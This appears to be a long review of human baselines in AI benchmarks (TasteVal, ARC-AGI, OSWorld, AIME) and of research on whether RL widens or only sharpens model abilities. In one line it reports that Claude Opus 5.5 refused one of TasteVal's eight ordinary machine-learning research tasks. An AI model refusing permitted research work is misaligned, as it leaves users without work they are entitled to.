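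*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of long research tasks, uses the best human attempt as its baseline. It is meant to measure how well people and models choose machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. A person or model describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out on a single high-end chip. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours. The eight tasks are all private and cover areas such as fine-tuning and selecting training data.

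Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

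The average human attempt cost $9,123, including wages at $119 an hour, so 24 attempts cost about $219,000. The median person worked for 67 hours. The expense probably explains why each task had only about three attempts. METR, a research group that times people on software tasks, has also had trouble getting baselines for long tasks.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time the model and the experts' best attempt need to reach the same score. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much chip time as the experts' best attempt. A separate measure compares final scores on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

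| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert attempt on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
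| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above the experts. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven hardly changes the result. Its lead looks much larger when measured in compute than in final score. The best models' compute multiplier has also grown faster, doubling every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their final score relative to the experts has doubled only every 14.6 months.

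The baseline is hard to beat because a model's result is the average of six attempts per task, while the human result is the best of two or three. If human scores on a task follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above. Opus 5.5 therefore probably beat the average recruit by more than the table shows.

The intervals leave out some uncertainty, however. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for variation between tasks and between model runs but held the human results fixed. Human performance varied widely, so another 24 experts might have produced a higher or lower baseline. The compute multipliers of the newest models are also partly indirect, because the researchers compared these models with Opus 5.0 and then converted the results into human units.

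Practice may also have affected the human scores. A monitoring program rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or specified code. The best human attempts averaged 5.6 rejections, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all human attempts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten, which suggests that people were still learning how to use the system. Rejections used no chip time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't think they clearly held the experts back.

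The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

In a harder version of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The human baseline still came from people who could see their scores, and their results might have fallen just as much on the harder version, so the lower multiplier doesn't show that the model is worse than experts there.

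### Representative adults or experts

For claims about general intelligence, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose comparing models with a different group, a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. People and models would take the same private tests, with the same instructions, answer formats and tools.

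Each faculty's score would then be the percentage of the sample that the model outperforms. A model above the sample's median in all ten faculties would exceed a standard somewhat higher than the median adult's performance, since the sample leaves out people with less schooling.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to define very high ability by the 99th percentile rather than the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Estimating even the 99th percentile requires a large sample. If a model outscores everyone in a random sample of 24 people, up to about 12% of the population could still be better than it, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a sample of about 300.

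A representative sample can also expose problems with the answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, paid 117 people $15 an hour to answer questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, moral judgement and other people's beliefs. On average, they agreed with the official answers just under 70% of the time. On one benchmark, about telling supportive language from unsupportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less often than random guessing would. A model that scores 90% on such a test agrees with the benchmark's makers more often than ordinary people do, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has greater social ability.

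A representative sample is much less useful for specialist work. Skilled non-experts with web access scored 34% on GPQA, so most adults would probably score close to chance, and a model could beat nearly all of them without being useful to a chemist. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, favours experts because many people treat expert performance as the threshold for high competence. Deciding who counts as an expert is difficult. GPQA's checkers included people still working towards a PhD, while TasteVal's recruits had worked on closely related research.

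The right comparison group for a human baseline depends on what someone wants to claim. Beating the median adult in ten cognitive faculties would be better evidence of general ability than beating physicists at physics, but a company deciding whether to rely on a model for physics needs to compare it with physicists.

### What evaluators should report

*STREAM* separates the minimum that a developer should report about a human baseline from what earns full credit.

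| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part, with their qualifications and fields of expertise | How the evaluators recruited them, including any likely bias |
| Results | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, and how long a typical question took |
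| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the score | Details supporting the reason, and the main weaknesses of the alternative |

Motivation matters because a human baseline is easier to beat if the people tested don't try hard. In *STREAM*'s invented example of good reporting, experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and nearly all rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

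Several of the rules draw on a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues. As *STREAM* summarizes their advice, evaluators should calculate in advance how many participants they need, since small samples often make baselines noisy. To save money, some evaluators give people a shortened or modified test, which makes the comparison with models less reliable. Wei's team criticizes reports that place a model "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise.

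*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the full standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. OpenAI's GPQA announcement, which predates the standard, would also do badly, because its text gives the experts' qualifications but none of the other basic facts about them.

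### Matching time, cost and attempts

A developer who claims that a model would reach a certain place in a contest should test it under the contest's rules. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with the contestants' limits of ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The higher score shows only that the model could produce gold-level solutions when allowed far more attempts than contestants get.

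Even under contest rules, the model wrote many more programs than it submitted and used tests and a scoring function to choose among them. Choosing at random would have given 156 points. Selecting programs this way seems fair, because contestants also test and discard ideas before they submit.

The natural way to test whether a model knows more than a typical specialist is to compare one attempt by the model with one attempt by the average specialist, in the specialist's own field. Both should have the same tools and enough time that more wouldn't help much. A user could also take a majority vote over 64 of the model's answers, since that doesn't require the answer key, but it takes 64 times as much compute and may be closer to consulting a group.

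A fair cost comparison gives the human and the model the same budget. Opus 5.5's attempts at TasteVal cost $282 on average, so the fee for one expert attempt would cover about 32 of them. A customer could run all 32 and keep the one with the best validation score, which requires no secret information. The published comparison therefore probably understates what a model can do for an expert's fee. On tasks without an automatic score, somebody has to read the attempts to find a good one, and the model's cost should include that person's pay.

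Time per attempt is less informative here. The median model attempt took 48 hours, compared with 67 hours of work for a person, but everyone had to use all 40 hours of chip time, so nobody could have finished much faster than the models did.

Before a laboratory lets a model replace an expert's judgement, it should also know whether the model is more accurate when it is more confident. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and a separate group of experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20% of the time and the models 14% to 26%, which gave the best models a small lead. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. A laboratory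 could therefore choose to act only on the experts' most confident predictions, but choosing the models' predictions this way wouldn't improve accuracy.

To claim that a model is better than any person, a developer would have to test it against the best people available, with plenty of time, good tools and the option of working together. No GPQA score could support this claim because, according to the blog post on reasoning performance, three experts, one from each of the test's three sciences, could be expected to answer every question correctly between them.

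## Benchmarks on which models have matched or passed people

When a model passes a human baseline, RL may account for all of the result or only a little of it. It accounts for all of it if the system learned by RL from scratch, and most of it if the developer added only RL to a base model. Outsiders can seldom tell how much RL contributed to the commercial models that hold today's records.

### Board games and contest mathematics

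AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest case of RL taking a system past human level. It started out knowing only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and learned each game by playing against itself, with the result as its only reward. DeepMind tested it against leading programs, which were already stronger than any human player, and it was beating them in all three games within a day of training. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so RL accounts for everything it learned. It also searched ahead before each move, so some of its strength came from inference compute.

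Among language models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closest to this experiment. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from two or three correct answers out of 15 to nearly 12, passing the average of all human contestants. RL was the only training between the two scores, so it caused the whole rise, including the part that came through longer answers. Beating the average contestant is a modest result, though, because the best contestants score far above that average.

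### ARC-AGI-1: puzzles from a few examples

The ARC-AGI series has a longer record of models catching up with people, though RL's contribution is harder to determine. AI researcher François Chollet released version 1 in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, describes all three. A version 1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry, and people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one.

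The human score again depends on who took the test. Two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

Language models started far below either group. In a statement reposted by Willison (2024), Chollet put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a compute limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The higher score was above the average online worker's and below those of the two private testers. The comparison is loose because o3's scores came from a separate, "semi-private" set of 100 puzzles (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough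 High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

If Kourabi and Patel are right that o3 and GPT-4o share a base model, the 70-point gap between their scores came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Besides RL on unrelated problems, OpenAI had trained o3 on version 1's public training puzzles, and o3 reasoned at much greater length. The foundation reports that base models without such reasoning still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, so better pretraining alone hadn't been enough.

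Models had passed the better of the two private testers by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5%. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, ten entries between June and November have exactly this score and none is higher. The models may all be failing the same faulty or ambiguous puzzle, in which case version 1 can no longer measure differences between them.

### ARC-AGI-2: several rules at once

Version 2 came out in March 2025. It kept the format, but each puzzle combined several rules or steps and took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. Its leaderboard therefore lists humans at 100%.

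This 100% is the panel's combined score, like the score three experts would get if a question counted as solved when any of them got it right. The forum post on the human baseline puts a typical tester's score between 48% and 53%, since on average 4.8 of the 9 or 10 people who tried each of the 120 semi-private puzzles solved it.

The two-solver rule also admits some puzzles that hardly anyone can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping hard ones, which may also have lowered the average score. A few puzzles may have more than one defensible answer, which would lower everyone's score.

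GPT-5.2 matched the average tester around the end of 2025, scoring 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026, far above the average tester but still below the panel. A commenter on the forum post had predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%.

The foundation suspects that models were trained heavily on puzzles like those in versions 1 and 2. Any developer can have a model invent and solve such puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. As evidence, the foundation points to a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's own colour code, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the benchmark or said which number stood for which colour. Gemini 3's training data must therefore have included ARC-AGI data. The trace doesn't show whether Google included it deliberately or how much it helped.

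Teams with small budgets have also caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's contest scored 24% on version 2 in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% in twelve hours on four modest graphics chips. Several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent checks and revises their solutions. Only one of the submissions selected for version 2 used weights that Frieder had trained further with RL, and Frieder credits many design choices rather than any single one. But the system runs on an open model from Alibaba's Qwen series, so it also benefits from whatever RL Alibaba did.

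### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Version 3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. Players see a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. They know which actions are available but have to discover what the actions do, what the rules are and how to win. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The foundation published only 25 games and gave the private ones mostly different mechanics, so that practising on the public games would help less.

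In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes testing the games on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They came for 90-minute sessions and got about $130, plus $5 for every game they completed. Each person had one attempt at a game and had never seen it before. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level.

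The foundation concludes that people can solve 100% of version 3, but the typical tester did much worse. Its figures for the public games, which are easier than the private ones, add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, while only 2 of 14 completed another.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level $l$, the foundation takes roughly the median number of actions, $h_l$, among the people who finished that level. If a model finishes it in $a_l$ actions, its score for the level is

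$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

(The printed formula puts the limit of 1.15 inside the square, but the accompanying text caps each level at 115%, as here.) A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on:

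$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\text{finished}} l}{\sum_{\text{all}} l},\ \frac{\sum_{\text{all}} l\,S_l}{\sum_{\text{all}} l}\right).$$

Because of the first term, a model can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. In a game with five levels, a model that never finishes the last one can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The overall score is the average across games.

A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as the median person who completed each level. People who got stuck on a level don't count toward that level's baseline. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

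A critic posting as momom2 calls the launch comparison of 100% for humans with under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the scoring guarantees a high human score and leaves little room to show superhuman play. That criticism is fair about the 100%, but the average tester still scored 48%, about a hundred times the best model's score at launch, so the gap was real.

### How scores on version 3 rose so fast

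When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next releases, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Just over five months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
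| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens.

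*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more elaborate harness raised the same model's score on those games to 95.35%. The harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan its moves. The weights were the same in all three tests, so none of the 82-point gain came from RL. The gain might be smaller on unseen games. Zeng's team could study the public games, and when the model scored below 80 on one, they ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

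The scores with memory features seem to give a fairer comparison with people than the standard scores. Human testers could remember their thinking from a move earlier, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its products. The foundation keeps the standard harness so that it can test every developer's model the same way, and it now publishes both scores. Zeng's harness gives a model more help than the testers had, since they couldn't write and run programs.

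With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could finish the games. Astra kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next.

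The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The best run on the standard harness used less memory but cost more, at $26,098.

Harness changes can't explain the whole rise. The press often reported OpenAI's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, came from the standard harness. On that same harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, an increase that must come from the model.

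OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of this came from RL. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits pretraining, RL and alignment work together. OpenAI says its memory settings don't specifically target the benchmark, but neither its announcement nor the foundation's report mentions whether Astra had trained on similar games. The foundation warns that developers could train on large numbers of generated lookalike games. It tries to discount scores that come from such training, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

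Scores on version 2 don't reliably predict scores on version 3. In autumn 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on version 2 and 72.4% on version 3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Training on grid puzzles could produce this pattern by raising version 2 scores without teaching a model to explore. The pattern could also come from differences in how much the developers trained their models on long tasks, or in the harness, which the results page doesn't specify.

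Frieder's open system suggests that a good score doesn't require secret training on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's version 3 games in nine hours on one graphics card. Each agent tests its guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saves what it learns in files. The system did not update its weights in response to the test games, although in one submission it switched to RL-trained weights after six hours.

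### Using a computer

OSWorld measures whether a model can operate ordinary software. It has 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, and task-specific programs check the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of the human score of about 72%. The human score comes from computer-science students who hadn't seen the tasks before.

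That baseline is out of date. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, has since fixed more than 300 problems in it, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and unreliable checks. Some of these problems may have caused the students to fail tasks, so they would probably score higher on the repaired version. A model that scores 73% on that version hasn't necessarily outperformed them. Models released since the Index have probably passed 72%, judging by their scores on a much harder successor.

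OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A model needs hundreds of steps for each, compared with about 30 in the original. On the subset that works without internet access, OpenAI reports scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which took roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation.

Astra's 72.6% isn't comparable to the old human score, though the two numbers are close. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, the benchmark checks each task at many points. OpenAI's figure is the average share of these checks that the model passed, while Epoch AI's chart counts only fully completed tasks. A model that passed nine out of ten equally weighted checks on every task would score 90% by OpenAI's measure and 0% by Epoch AI's. The human figure of 1.6 hours is a time, so it doesn't show whether models complete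 more of the tasks than people do.

RL probably contributed to these gains, since labs buy replicas of websites and office programs for models to practise on. But no developer has published a before-and-after test of RL for computer use like the one for R1-Zero.

### Reading a clock

People still lead on some tasks that look far easier. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in the *AI Index Report 2026* got 50.1% right and people got 90.1%. That score predates the models of autumn 2026, so the gap may have narrowed. Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so models are improving quickly at that kind of visual task.

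### What the early crossings share

| Task | People compared | Human score | Model score | Date | What is known of RL's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go, shogi | Programs stronger than any person | – | AlphaZero beat them | 2017 | All of the learning |
| AIME 2024 | All contestants | Their average | R1-Zero: 77.9%, above average | January 2025 | All of the rise from 15.6%, partly through longer answers |
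| ARC-AGI-1 | Online workers, on other puzzles | 64% on average | o3: 75.7% | December 2024 | Mixed with practice puzzles and longer reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Better of two private testers | 98% | Claude Fable 5: 98.5% | June 2026 | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester | 48–53% | GPT-5.2: 52.9% | End of 2025 | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Whole panel | 100% | GPT-6.2: 95.8% (not matched) | November 2026 | Unknown |
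| ARC-AGI-3 | Median player who finished each level | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% with memory features | November 2026 | Unknown; harness very important |
| OSWorld | Computer-science students | About 72% | 66.3% (not matched) | *AI Index 2026* | Probably some |
| ClockBench | Human test takers | 90.1% | 50.1% (not matched) | *AI Index 2026* | Unknown |

In the two cases where RL clearly produced the gains, a program could check results with very little computation, and practice was plentiful. AlphaZero could play as many games as needed, and DeepSeek had a large stock of contest questions with answer keys. The foundation proposes a similar rule in its version 3 paper, arguing that reasoning models can automate a domain if the base model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on what is correct.

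Part of this pattern comes from how people build benchmarks. Researchers prefer tasks that a program can grade, because grading by hand is slow and expensive. Most of the benchmarks on which a model could match or pass people are therefore easy to grade, regardless of what RL is good at.

Models need more than easily checked answers to score well on a benchmark. ARC-AGI-1 has had such answers since 2019, but language models scored close to zero on it for years. One likely reason is that RL needs some successes to reinforce. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 5%, which was enough for RL to build on.

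Clock reading is an exception that is harder to explain. A program can generate any number of clock images along with the correct times, and models already read half of them correctly. By all the conditions described so far, models should have passed people early. Perhaps the models couldn't see the hands precisely enough, which rewarding correct answers may not fix, or perhaps no developer thought clock reading was worth a training run.

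Models have also reached high human standards on work that is hard to check. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because they were too hard to grade. Either skill at problems with checkable answers carried over to proofs, or Google found another way to grade them.

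Models have also passed human baselines on many benchmarks without RL on checkable answers. Image classifiers did so on ImageNet, and language models on SuperGLUE, a set of reading tests, years before labs ran this kind of RL at scale. For both benchmarks, models had plenty of labelled examples or related text to learn from, which suggests that abundant practice matters whatever the training method.

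ARC-AGI-3 is the hardest test of that idea because the foundation designed it to give models little to practice on. Models matched people on it in five months, faster than on either earlier version. If developers trained them on thousands of similar games, the result fits the idea. If they didn't, models can now learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, and the foundation was wrong to think in April that their reasoning was still tied to domains they had trained on. Even then, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike paid freelance projects, where people still do better than models.

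## Whether training adds new abilities

R1-Zero's jump on AIME may have come from RL teaching the model to solve problems that were out of its reach, or from RL making it reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Pass@1 can't distinguish between these explanations because it rises in both cases. Researchers therefore give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and check which problems it can solve at all.

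### Many attempts at each problem

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, $N$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. So for one problem

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N,$$

and a benchmark's pass@N is the average over its problems. To estimate it, an evaluator draws $n$ attempts, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates how often a random $N$ of them would include a success:

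$$1 - \binom{n-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}.$$

When $N = n$, this is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, so one correct attempt in a thousand is enough for a score of 1.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Before RL, a model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
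| 1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 1,024 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model solves far more problems on a single attempt, but the model before training solves more when both get 18 or more attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve of problems solved against number of attempts.

### The case that RL only sharpens

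In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover in real models. They compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with RL-trained versions of those models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Both versions got the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

The RL versions solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

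Lucky answers don't seem to explain this. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

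Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. They also found that the base model assigned the RL model's answers about the same probability as its own most typical answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Their explanation is that the base model's tendencies determine which solutions it attempts, and RL can strengthen only those. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on R1's reasoning raised its pass@N score at every N, since a stronger teacher can supply solutions that the student wouldn't find.

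The evidence that RL *narrows* what a model can solve is weaker. In the longest run, pass@256 on held-out problems fell from 69.1% to 63.9% while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%. But that run repeated its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the held-out ones, so by then the model was probably learning the training problems themselves. When the team compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the held-out problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six slightly beat the base model.

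Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025), by contrast, reported that prolonged RL widened the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues write that the large gains generally came on tasks where the base model had solved few problems. Liu's team suspected that earlier studies had stayed within one field, such as mathematics, and stopped training before the model had really explored, according to Wen, Liu and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025).

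### Building new skills from old ones

It is hard to show that a skill is new when the base model was trained on much of the internet. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 deletes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts each letter in quotation marks. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict what each function does to a string. Then they hid the definitions and used RL to train the model on nested pairs, such as func_16 applied to the output of func_15, rewarding it only for the right final string.

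RL on problems that combined two functions improved the model's accuracy on longer chains, made from functions it hadn't practised combining. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. RL on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90% but left it near zero on chains of three or more. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same paired problems barely helped with longer chains either, so the model needed both the paired problems and RL.

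The skill even carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One model had learned Countdown's basic steps but had practised combining only string functions, and it solved 35% of unseen three-step puzzles. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on Countdown itself also solved puzzles with more numbers and with solution structures they hadn't practised.

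Yuan and colleagues think that Yue's team missed such gains because its benchmarks mixed easy and hard problems. Where the base model already succeeds within a few hundred attempts, it has little need to learn anything new. On the longer chains, where the base model's pass@N was near zero, RL raised pass@N substantially.

Other experiments limit this result. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that RL had made good at two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan attributes this to the training, which included no combined problems and so never rewarded combining the skills. The results of *Select and Improve* (2026) are harder to explain this way, because its RL did use combined problems, in chains of three to five parts. RL helped a lot if the model had already been trained on worked examples with two parts. Without that training, RL didn't help at all, even though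 the model had learned every individual step.

The two results may be compatible. Yuan's model started RL on chains of two, which it could sometimes solve, while the other model started on chains of at least three. If every attempt at such a chain failed, RL had no success to reinforce. On this reading, RL can build a new skill out of old ones, provided the first combinations are easy enough for the model to solve by chance.

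Two other studies suggest that the effect extends beyond string puzzles. In *Composition-RL* (2026), RL on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a small artificial language and pretraining data that the researchers knew in full. After RL, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. In Shen's chess experiments, RL brought out moves on hard puzzles that had been nearly absent before.

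### One training set, opposite results

Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) found both widening and narrowing in the same experiment. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Each step used 512 problems, with 16 attempts per problem. They also trained a second Qwen model on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The table gives results after RL on mathematics alone.

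| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@1024 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

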